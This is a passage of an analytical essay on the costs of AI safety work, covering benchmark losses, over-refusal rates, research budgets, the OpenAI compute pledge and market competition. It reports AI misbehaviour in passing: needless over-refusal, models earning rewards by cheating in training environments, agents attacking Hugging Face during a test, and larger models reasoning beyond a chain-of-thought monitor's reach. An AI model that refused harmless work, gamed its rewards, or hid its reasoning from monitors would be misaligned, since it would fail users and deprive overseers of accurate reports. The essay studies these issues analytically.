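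The boundary between intended and collateral losses of capability is not always clear. Someone who defends a network needs to know how attackers break in, so a refusal that stops an attacker may also stop a legitimate user. The loss is then partly intended and partly collateral. Safety benchmarks can also include odd choices of "harmful" questions. One that Huang and colleagues show asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The reasoning model found the right word, which counted against its safety. After training on SafeChain, the model still didn't refuse but no longer got the word right, which a language teacher would consider a loss of capability with no benefit.

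Developers can withhold an ability or prevent the model from acquiring it. Refusal training withholds the ability but leaves the knowledge in the model's parameters. Several earlier studies, summarised by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, found that later fine-tuning can erode these refusals even when the new training data is harmless. Filtering the pretraining text can prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* cites work in which thorough filtering left models "deeply ignorant of targeted technical topics". This ignorance is harder to undo than refusal, but it affects every user, whereas a company that relies on refusals can still give trusted users a version that answers.

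### How much of the loss is avoidable

The training method causes most of the large losses in reasoning and general knowledge. This is clearest where researchers changed one part of the training and the score recovered. Rewriting the safety examples restored between 20% and 77% of what a model had lost. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, ThinkSafe lowered the five models' general ability by an average of 3.5 points and on-policy training lowered it by 0.4, so nearly nine tenths of ThinkSafe's loss came from the way it trains. On mathematics and GPQA alone, the losses are 4.4 and 2.1 points, and the share falls to about half.

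The best methods leave only a small loss of capability. Under null-space projection, *SAVeR²* and on-policy training, no model with seven billion parameters or more lost more than about one and a half points of general ability on average, while the smallest, with 0.6 billion, lost nearly four. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* similarly interprets the earlier literature as showing that remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight drawback. These losses are upper limits on the unavoidable loss relative to the starting model, and the next method may lower them. None of the experiments supports a lower limit above zero. They also don't measure how much better the same models would have become if all the computing had gone into capability.

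Over-refusal is a better candidate than reasoning loss for a real conflict within one training run. It rose under the same methods that kept reasoning almost intact, and training cannot remove one of its causes, which is that people with different intentions can use identical words. How much of the measured increase comes from this cause is unknown, but over-refusal fell from 48% to 22% after a single addition to the training, which suggests that a good part of the increase is avoidable.

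## Competition between safety research and capability research for money, people and computing power

Lost test scores and needless refusals are problems with one particular model, but competition for research resources starts earlier, when a company or a donor decides who gets the money, staff and chips. The loss is an opportunity cost, meaning whatever the same resources would have produced in their next-best use. If a company gives a thousand chips to a safety team, capability research loses something if the company would otherwise have used them to train a stronger model. It loses nothing if the chips would have been used to answer customers' requests, though customers then wait a little longer.

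### Dividing a fixed budget

The simplest model has one budget, two kinds of research and diminishing returns, so that each extra million buys less progress than the one before. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ again be the resources for safety and capability research, $B$ their total, and $P_s$ and $P_c$ the progress that each kind of research makes:

$$R_s + R_c = B, \qquad P_s = \sqrt{R_s}, \qquad P_c = \sqrt{R_c}.$$

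With a budget of 100 million dollars, three possible divisions look like this.

| Safety budget | Capability budget | Safety progress | Capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.16 | 9.49 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Raising the safety budget from 10 to 20 million increases safety progress by 41% and lowers capability progress by 6%. Raising it again to 50 million increases safety progress by another 58% but lowers capability progress by another 21%. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but with any two curves that flatten out, the same gain in safety progress reduces capability progress only slightly while the safety budget is small, and by more as the budget grows.

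How a research director should divide the money depends on how much she values each kind of progress. If she values one unit of safety progress as much as $v$ units of capability progress, the best division is $R_s = v^2 R_c$. Spending 10 million on safety and 90 million on capabilities is right for someone who values a unit of safety progress at a third of a unit of capability progress, and spending 20 and 80 million is right for someone who values it at half.

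### When the total can grow

In practice, extra money for safety may come from somewhere other than capability research. Let $d$, the displacement rate, be the part of each extra safety dollar that capability research loses:

$$\Delta R_c = -d\,\Delta R_s.$$

If the budget is fixed, $d = 1$. When the safety budget in the example rises from 10 to 20 million, capability progress falls by 6% if $d$ is 1, by 3% if $d$ is 0.5, and not at all if $d$ is 0. The rate can also be negative. If a reputation for safety helps a company raise money, so that 10 million spent on safety brings in an extra 5 million for capability research, capability progress rises by 3%.

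A fast-growing budget doesn't by itself make $d$ small. A company whose budget doubles can double its spending on both safety and capability research. But if investors would have supplied the extra money anyway, any of it spent on safety could still have been spent on capability research.

The displacement rate also depends on who pays. A charity that supports an independent safety laboratory would probably never have paid for a company's next large model, so its money displaces almost no capability research. But the laboratory spends that money on salaries, and it may hire some of its researchers from capability teams. If five of its ten researchers would otherwise have been building stronger models, the displacement rate is close to zero for money and one half for people, a difference that a single figure for "resources" would hide.

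### Staff

Unlike money, people have particular skills and preferences about what they work on, so a company can move them quickly only to work similar to what they already do.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large shift of staff towards security. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because the new model Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

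The figure of 150 mainly measures what Anthropic's products lost. Only the researchers who left pretraining or reinforcement learning were a direct transfer from capability research, and Anthropic gives no number for them. Much of the work was also not research. For example, teams blocked outbound traffic from the computing clusters and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy). This work counts as safety because it protects against misuse, but we can infer little from it about how many capability researchers could switch to studying what a model is trying to do. Still, the episode shows that a company can redirect a good part of its staff when it believes the danger is urgent.

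OpenAI has moved people too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which has data up to October, reports that documented working weeks on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work, and the two have different displacement rates. When a researcher leaves a capability team, that team directly loses a researcher. A new hire takes nothing away from OpenAI's capability research if the company would not otherwise have filled the post, though another company may have lost a capability or safety researcher.

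Some people who work on safety would not do capability research for the same employer. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more intelligent than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people, but that both leaders had resigned and at least six safety researchers from other teams had left in the preceding months. One of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. When such people leave, cutting safety posts doesn't give the company an equal number of experienced capability researchers.

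Departures also complicate the growth figures, because a count of working weeks gives a new recruit's week the same weight as a senior employee's. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed three senior people who had recently left OpenAI: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, formerly head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

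### Computing power and the 20% pledge

A company can raise money or hire someone within months, but it has to order chips and find electricity for them well in advance. A chip also can't run two experiments at once. According to Kahn, OpenAI's leaders reassessed the allocation of computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The total barely changes within a quarter, so almost every chip given to a safety team is unavailable to other teams.

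OpenAI made its best-known commitment of computing power to safety research in July 2023, when it founded the Superalignment team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence. The promise covered work on the problem as a whole. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

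The words "secured to date" tie the pledge to the computing power secured by July 2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise, doubles its total every year, and always reserves 20 units for alignment. It would keep its promise even as alignment's share fell from 20% to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

Even the yearly amount was unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years", or perhaps 1 or 2% at first with most of it in the last year. About half a dozen sources told Kahn that, on any of these readings, the team never received anything close to 20%. Leaders routinely rejected its requests for flex capacity. The team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the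 shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the problem had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

According to Tech Brew, a later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, the team's other leader, said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The accounts are consistent enough to make it almost certain that the team got far less than a fifth. It is harder to determine whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because computing power that other teams used for alignment could count toward it, and nobody had agreed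 how to calculate the total.

These reports also don't show that capability research received the computing power. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests that at least part of the competition came from products. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended an approach that puts more weight on testing the models under development. Such testing also uses computing power for safety, but it is a different kind of safety work from what the team was founded to do.

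In 2026 OpenAI announced another 20% figure, easily confused with the pledge, for the extra computing power used by a new system that monitors its most capable models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains how the system works. Simple detectors that need little computing power read the model's internal activity token by token and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for closer analysis. Together they add about 20% to the computing power of the work they monitor, though this varies widely between workloads. As Xataka points out, this is not 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If the company used 30 of every 100 chips for monitored work, the monitoring would need another six. Those chips would be used to run the models safely, so they add nothing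 to the computing power available for safety research, and may reduce it if they are taken from that research.

### Spillovers

The model so far assumes that safety research produces only safety and capability research only capability. To relax this, let each unit of safety progress also add $\sigma$ units of capability progress:

$$P_c = \sqrt{R_c} + \sigma\sqrt{R_s}.$$

With the fixed budget of 100 million dollars, every dollar for safety comes out of capability research. If $\sigma$ is a half, raising safety funding from 10 million to 20 million dollars increases capability progress from 11.07 to 11.18, even though capability research loses 10 million dollars. In this example, the same shift in funding increases capability progress whenever $\sigma$ is above about 0.41. Safety and capability research can therefore compete for every dollar even when more progress in one doesn't mean less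 progress in the other.

RLHF is the standard example of an alignment method that also increased capability, because it made models much better at carrying out tasks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain that this was predictable. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences over general tasks can increase its general ability. They find that work on truthfulness also mixes safety with capability, since a model can become more truthful by knowing more, by judging its own certainty better or by honestly reporting what it believes. Knowing more increases capability, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

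Other lines of safety research can also improve capabilities. Scalable oversight methods help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. One such method uses a model to find errors in another model's answers, which can catch misbehaviour but can also clean up training data. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network, and developers can use the findings to improve its performance.

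Capability research can also improve safety. Pretraining, which developers adopted because it makes models more accurate, also makes them more robust and makes unusual inputs easier to detect. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that an agent with a better model of the world is less likely to cause harm by accident, and that an agent that plans further ahead may avoid actions it can't reverse. The same improvements would help an agent with harmful aims achieve them, so they call the effect of capability on safety mixed.

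Some work serves both safety and capability research. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks its models train on, for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Some let a model earn rewards by cheating, which Anthropic believes contributes heavily to misaligned behaviour, and others were broken. Repairing them slowed capability research by delaying new tasks, but it also helped that research, because a model learns little of use from a broken task.

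People disagree about whether it is good for safety research to spill over into capability. A research director with a budget sees the spillover as lowering the cost of safety research, while someone who fears that very strong systems will arrive before anyone can control them sees it as a harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika take the second view seriously and call these gains "capabilities externalities", after the economists' term for effects on people outside a transaction.

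### Measuring safety relative to capability

They propose a two-step test as a remedy. A researcher with a new method first measures how much it improves a safety score, such as how well a model resists inputs designed to fool it. She then measures whether it also raises scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A method that raises the safety score and leaves the capability scores roughly unchanged has improved the balance between safety and capability. If both rise, the method may have done no more for safety than ordinary progress would have.

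One example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice that an input is unlike anything in its training, such as a photograph of an object it has never seen. The usual score is the chance that the model ranks an anomalous image as stranger than a normal one. Image models with higher accuracy tend to score better, so a researcher can raise the score just by building a more accurate model. But some methods raise it without much change in accuracy. Specific safety work also appears necessary, since on one plot of anomaly score against accuracy, the trend line reaches only about 88% even at perfect accuracy.

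Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio can mislead. Suppose that across ordinary models, each extra point of capability comes with two extra points of safety, so that a model with a capability score of 80 has a safety score of 60, and a model with 84 has 68. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, although the second model has only moved along the usual trend. A better measure is how far a model's safety score lies above that trend. A method that raises safety to 68 while leaving capability at 80 puts the model eight points above it.

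In 2024, both men took part in a larger study that applied this check to safety benchmarks, comparing scores across dozens of models. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with general capability. The study used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a rise as progress on safety. The safety gain can still be real despite a strong correlation, since a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer whatever the reason. But money spent on raising the score may buy an improvement that capability research would have produced anyway.

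Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities because certain dangers appear only in stronger systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the stronger systems and then study them. This answer was more convincing for academics in 2022 than it is for safety staff at a company that builds the strongest models, because their own colleagues are advancing capabilities. Another objection is that a well-meaning organisation should race to be first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, or that racing reduces risk more than putting the same resources into safety.

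They also warn against dividing researchers into opposing "safety vs. capabilities" camps. Their test compares methods, and they want safety and capability researchers to cooperate, much as security engineers do with other programmers.

### Which research counts as safety research

The budget model requires classifying research as either safety or capability research. One criticism is that this is a mistake, because safety and capability are properties of AI systems, not of research projects. Important findings tend to be useful in many areas, often in ways nobody foresaw. RLHF would have counted as safety research when it was new, but a company that uses it today to improve a product could reasonably count it as capability research.

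Researchers also disagree about how great the danger is. Those who expect alignment to be very difficult may regard most existing safety research as useless or even harmful, while those who expect it to be manageable count far more work as helpful. Most machine learning research is neither safety research nor capability research, because it improves performance on a narrow task, such as reading X-rays, and has little effect on general capability or on the safety of general systems.

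Any figure for safety's share of research depends on definitions. For example, a company might have 100 researchers, of whom 10 study misalignment, 15 work on RLHF, 35 make general models stronger and 40 build applications.

| | RLHF not counted as safety | RLHF counted as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all researchers | 10% | 25% |
| Share without applications | 17% | 42% |

A critic of the company could truthfully cite the 10% figure and its press office the 42% figure. OpenAI's published figures are also incomplete. The reported 1 to 2% of computing power covered only one team, although safety work also went on elsewhere in the company. The 77% is a growth rate, so it doesn't show whether the share was large or small.

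The same critics propose sorting research by two other features. One is whether it aims at the worst a system might do, including very rare misbehaviour, rather than at average performance. The other is whether it tries to understand a system's inner workings rather than just its behaviour. On this scheme, making models larger is typical capability research, working out the mechanisms inside a network is close to typical alignment research, and RLHF lies nearer the capability end. The scheme has the advantage that one can apply it before knowing how a project will turn out. But it doesn't measure effects, so a project at the safety end could still do more for capability than for safety.

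### Who uses the results

The two-step test and the sorting scheme both evaluate the research itself. Another argument is that this can't settle whether the research makes people safer, because that depends on who uses it and for what. An obedient AI will help its user build an unsafe AI if asked, and a truthful AI will answer questions about how to build one. A company can use interpretability tools to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, or to find faults sooner and release it earlier.

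On this view, progress on alignment almost always brings powerful AI closer. A company that learns how to make a model do what people want can sell it sooner, and its developers can use it to work faster. Getting powerful AI sooner isn't necessarily bad, because if it arrives later, there may be many more chips for it to run on, and the change could be more abrupt.

The two-step test misses this kind of effect. A method that makes a model obey reliably may pass the test because it doesn't change the model's accuracy on ImageNet or its score in a video game, yet make the model worth far more to a company in a hurry. But "almost always" is a strong claim that rests on examples, and nobody has measured how large the effect is. The argument is also hard to use when choosing between projects, because researchers usually publish their results and can't control who reads them. It applies most strongly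 to people who can choose where to work or whom to tell about their results.

### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that human labour is a main input to research, which is changing, at least in part. According to OpenAI, the share of research tasks that its agents could complete alone rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By August, its research organisation was logging 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The figure has kept rising, and the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports an increase from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

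AI agents run on chips, so as they take over more of the work, competition for people becomes competition for computing power. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at customer prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The company's own costs are presumably lower. Help Net Security notes that computing power could become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

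A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff gives a rough idea of how they value computing power relative to staff. To keep their coding agents for three months, they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. For the typical respondent, then, losing 30% of the computing power was about as bad as losing 40% of the staff. The choices were hypothetical.

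If chips come to matter more than people, the balance between safety and capability research could shift without any change in the budget. Suppose progress depends on labour $L$ and computing power $K$:

$$P = \sqrt{LK}.$$

If a safety team has 10% of a company's researchers and 2% of its chips, and capability teams have the rest, safety accounts for about 4.5% of the company's total progress. If agents multiply everyone's labour by six, both sides speed up equally and safety's share stays the same. But if labour becomes so plentiful that more of it makes no difference, progress depends on chips alone, and safety's share drops to 2%. Hiring more safety researchers would then achieve little, and a promise about computing power would be worth far more than it was in 2023. Safety research that needs few chips would be less affected.

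OpenAI regards automation as partly a solution. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher, and the company aims to have one by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts are less confident, because progress on alignment might not keep up with the acceleration of other capabilities. One reason for doubt is that research is easiest to automate where a machine can check the result. It is much easier to confirm a higher score on a programming test than to confirm that a model will never deceive its developers, especially if it would do so only rarely and when it expected nobody to notice.

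For now, human labour remains scarce. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that agents are much less capable at real research than benchmarks suggest, because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer. He finds that the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts had implied. Their success rate also varies widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. If agents take over the routine work first, safety and capability research may compete hardest for people with good enough judgement to check the agents' work.

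## Whether safe system designs lose to less safe ones in the market

However a company divides its staff and chips, the system it sells has to compete with others. The claim of a competitiveness gap is that safe designs lose market share to less safe designs sold at the same time.

A company's success in the market depends on more than the safety of its product, so it doesn't by itself show whether safer designs lose customers. A careless company may beat a careful one because it has cheaper chips or better salespeople, in which case it would have won even if both had sold equally safe products. A careful company can also lead the market while its safety measures lose it customers, if its researchers are good enough to make up the difference. The cleanest test would be to sell two versions of one product that differ only in their safety measures and see which one people buy. Companies rarely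 do this in public, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Benchmark losses from safety training don't determine whether a model loses customers. A model that scores three points lower in mathematics may keep all its customers if its rivals lost as many points or if its buyers mostly want help writing letters. Safety work that delays a release by half a year may drive customers away even if scores don't fall.

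### Performance, cost and date

Kokotajlo's post for AI Impacts defines three kinds of competitiveness. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, and cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or run. It is date-competitive if its developers can create it sooner than the competition, or not much later. Most competitions reward all three qualities, but in very different proportions. A design that is weak in one quality can therefore still win if that quality matters little in the competition.

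Kokotajlo illustrates this with three imagined futures. In the first, an AI system becomes capable enough to start improving extremely fast, and its owner gains decisive power. Being first matters most, so a project whose system would be twice as capable at half the price loses if it needs another 100 days. In the second, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The most popular designs shape that world, so performance and cost decide the outcome and arriving late hardly matters. In the third, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade with the help of AI advisers. The faction with the best strategy wins even if it is poorer, so the quality of the advice matters far more than its price.

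He then rates three approaches to safety.

| Approach | Performance | Cost | Date | Where its weakness does little harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the most advanced systems to have human values | Very competitive | Fairly competitive | Weak | The gradual economy, which leaves time to get the training right |
| Train systems to imitate people, then scale them up | Weaker | Weaker | Decent | The sudden takeoff, where the system is already good enough and its owner can attract money |
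| Modify advanced systems so that they avoid large effects on the world | Depends on the task | Competitive | Fairly competitive | The gradual economy, but not the struggle between factions, whose advisers need to have an effect |

These ratings date from 2020, and Kokotajlo calls them "hot takes". Even if they are wrong, whether a safe design is competitive depends on what the competition rewards.

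Kokotajlo devised the distinctions while thinking about a more general worry, that aligned systems will refuse to cut certain ethical corners and at least one unaligned competitor will gain an advantage by cutting them. Any plan in which aligned systems have to outcompete unaligned ones would then look hopeless. He answers that the advantage may be small, in which case it decides the outcome only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. If the competition lasts long enough, many designs will appear and small differences will outweigh luck, but if it ends very quickly, nobody will have time to align anything. He suggests that the best hope may be a moderate pressure to be early.

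### Lost performance as extra computing power

Expressing lost performance as a cost helps buyers compare a safer model with a stronger one sold at a different price. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposes measuring how much more computing power an aligned model needs, at the time of use, to perform as well as the unaligned one. One way to use the extra power is to have the model write several answers and keep the best.

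If the aligned model has to write two answers for every task where the unaligned one writes a single answer, it needs twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%. In Leike's other example, the aligned model has to write four answers for a tenth of all tasks. He multiplies four by 10% and gets a tax of 40%. But the average number of answers per task is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3,$$

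so the extra computing power is 30%. Leike's 40% includes the first answer to each of the difficult tasks, which the unaligned model would have had to write as well. By that method, two answers for every task would be a tax of 200%. The figure that fits his own definition is 30%.

The conversion shows how quickly a loss of performance can become expensive. Suppose an unaligned model solves 80% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, a test recognises correct solutions, and the aligned model's attempts at any problem succeed independently with probability $p$. After $n$ attempts, the aligned model has solved a share of

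$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 60%, two attempts are enough, because they solve 84%. If $p$ is 30%, the model needs five attempts, a tax of 400%.

In practice, a model's attempts at the same task are not independent, and some failures repeat every time. A model that refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous will probably refuse it again, so using more computing power to repeat the request probably won't produce an answer. The method also requires a way to pick the best answer, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for legal advice.

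Leike treats a 10% tax as roughly a 10% higher price, which holds only if computing power makes up nearly all of the price. If it makes up half, a 10% tax raises the price by 5%. Similar arithmetic explains why Leike would accept a very high tax on AI systems that do alignment research. If this research would normally take computing power worth 1% of the cost of developing a new model, a 1,000% tax raises that to 11%, which a laboratory could still afford.

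### What it costs to make a model easier to monitor

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured a tax of this kind on reasoning models. A second model, the monitor, can read a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written working) for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a programming test. They define monitorability as the monitor's ability to predict a particular property of the reasoning model's behaviour. They score it by multiplying the share of cases with the property that the monitor detects by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

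OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The larger model may be harder to monitor because it can do more of its thinking internally, where the monitor can't read it. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a hundredfold, used reinforcement learning to train them all on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and ran each one with several amounts of reasoning.

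OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different losses. The first is extra computing power, because the small model needs more of it to match the large model's capability. The second is a slight loss of capability, because the large model could use that extra computing power to reason for longer, which would make it more capable than the small one, though harder to monitor. Customers would notice the first loss as a higher price and the second as slightly worse answers.

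The team trained each model only once, and one model's result was far from the trend. They tested capability on the kinds of task the models had trained on, so the loss may be larger on other tasks. They also left out waiting time, which might matter more to some customers than price. The experiment shows that a developer can gain a good deal of monitorability while giving up fairly little, at least with models of that generation. It involved no customers, so it can't show whether anyone would switch to a competitor over the difference.

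### Safety settings as a dial

Even a company that can train safe models cheaply has to decide how to test and run them. According to one argument, every advanced AI system will therefore have a dial, with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. The main examples are how long the system is tested, how much human approval it needs and how much autonomy it is allowed.

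Some testing makes a system more capable, because it shows the developers what goes wrong. Beyond a certain point, more testing still makes the system safer but uses time, staff and chips that could have gone into the next system. An agent that has to explain each plan and wait for a person to approve it is slower than one that acts alone, and it can never carry out a plan that no person understands. An agent with unrestricted internet access, money and extra computers can do more, but it can also do more damage before anyone stops it. Developers also choose how cautiously a system interprets laws and social customs, and a very cautious system will pass up some useful, harmless actions.

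Examples alone are weak evidence that a trade-off between safety and capability is inevitable. The argument is stronger if we consider what an exception would require. Nobody would want to give up more capability for safety if everyone were certain that the system was already safe, or if more testing and supervision were useless because the system could defeat them. The first case seems very unlikely for an advanced system. In the second, careful people would refuse to release the system, which is also a choice of safety over capability. This makes an inevitable trade-off plausible for powerful systems but doesn't prove it, and even a real trade-off can be too small for buyers to notice.

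If every proposal has a dial, having one is no reason to reject a proposal. Under this argument, the test is instead whether the tax is finite, meaning that a safe system with enough extra time, money and computing power could do everything an unsafe one could. If it could not, the next question is whether it could still do advanced safety research. If it could not do that either, the proposal is useless. If it could, it might help people find a better design.

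If an agent takes one hour to do a task alone and three hours with human approval, the tax is finite, and a patient customer might accept it. The tax of requiring approval is infinite for plans that no person can understand, since extra time doesn't help. An agent that requires approval, and so can't use those plans, could still be good enough for most of the market.

If the argument is right, some people will still trade safety for capability because they are ambitious, overconfident, or desperate to save a company or find a cure for a sick child. Liability insurance could in principle make them pay for the risk to others, but insurers can't price an unprecedented catastrophe, and after a large enough one nobody would be left to sue. People have less reason to make this trade when safety requires giving up little capability, and their own wish to keep their systems under control also discourages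 it. The argument is compatible with some form of law or coordination, but it doesn't establish what form that should take.

### Whether a lower tax is always better

According to this argument, a lower tax is better as long as the tax is finite. One critic accepts that dials are inevitable but rejects this rule, because it means judging a safety method by how little it hinders selfish people. The critic argues that society needs methods it can make everyone use, so inspectors must be able to tell whether someone has turned the dial down. The burden on the people being inspected is secondary. The critic adds that the word "tax" invites opposition, and that people who favour a rule tend to talk about enforcing it instead.

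The reply is that a safe design's low cost and its ease of inspection are separate qualities, and both increase compliance. Governments enforce taxes, but more people would evade an 80% tax than a 0.1% tax, because evading a small tax is not worth the expense and the risk of punishment. Enforcement will also be imperfect. Someone could develop AI in a secret military base or a country without effective laws, and suitable chips are already spread around the world. The critic largely agreed, and said that perfect enforcement would not be desirable.

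Suppose two safety measures give the same protection. One adds 5% to a product's cost, but nobody outside the company can check it. The other adds 15% and is easy to inspect. If safety is voluntary, a company loses less ground to its rivals with the first. If the law requires the second and inspectors enforce it, every seller pays the same 15%, so the measure puts none of them at a disadvantage. But if a seller escapes the law, its rivals' costs are 15% higher than its own, instead of the 5% the first measure would have added.

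### What customers reward

DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, is an early example of a safe design that seems to have lost to less safe ones. Its strict safety measures hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike treats the restrictions as a performance tax but warns that the link between them and DALL·E 2's lower use is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer.

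He expects a gap to especially hurt companies that sell access to similar language models. Businesses that connect their software to one of these models can easily switch to another supplier. He thinks even a 10% tax might be too much, because it could drive away many of a company's customers in the long run.

InstructGPT is evidence that safer designs can succeed in the market. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion on requests from OpenAI's users, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of similar size. So for most uses, alignment training helped these customers more than it hurt. Leike points out that the comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which might have made the product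 less attractive.

The two cases are easier to reconcile if one considers whom a safety measure protects. A programming agent that doesn't delete files without permission protects its buyer, so a company can advertise this and charge for it. A model that refuses to help design a biological weapon mainly protects people who aren't customers, and the customer may notice that it also refuses a harmless question about bacteria. One would therefore expect the market to reward reliability and obedience much more than protection of the public. The preference for InstructGPT is evidence about obedience, while DALL·E 2's restrictions mostly protected people other than customers.

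City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic has restricted the use of its chatbot for autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance, while rivals have signed broader agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic may well lose business from this one large customer because of its caution. But the restrictions cover what customers may do with the product, and a company could place the same restrictions on a dangerous model.

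Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing suggests that carelessness about safety can also lose a company business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors its models might develop faster than adequate safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a further warning that failing to manage safety risks could hurt the brand and the company's finances. Companies have to list whatever might harm investors, so these warnings don't show that customers have left over safety, or how many would.

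The filing also warns that a serious incident with any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring strict regulation. If that is true, the market penalty for carelessness is weaker than it might seem, because careful companies bear part of the damage that a careless one causes.

Sales figures are hard to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which he considers weak after its earlier growth. He thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI because many users disliked several versions of its model Opus, its model Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Users might dislike a model because it refuses too much or because it writes bad code, and we can't tell which from revenue. A company could find out by giving randomly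 chosen customers a version that refuses less and comparing how many in each group cancel. Unless such results are published, nobody outside the companies can measure how many customers pay for safety or leave over refusals.

### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

The companies' behaviour is another kind of evidence, since they know their customers and competitors better than outsiders do. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the protections each would require. The company committed to pausing development if a model reached a level before the protections were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this commitment with conditional ones.

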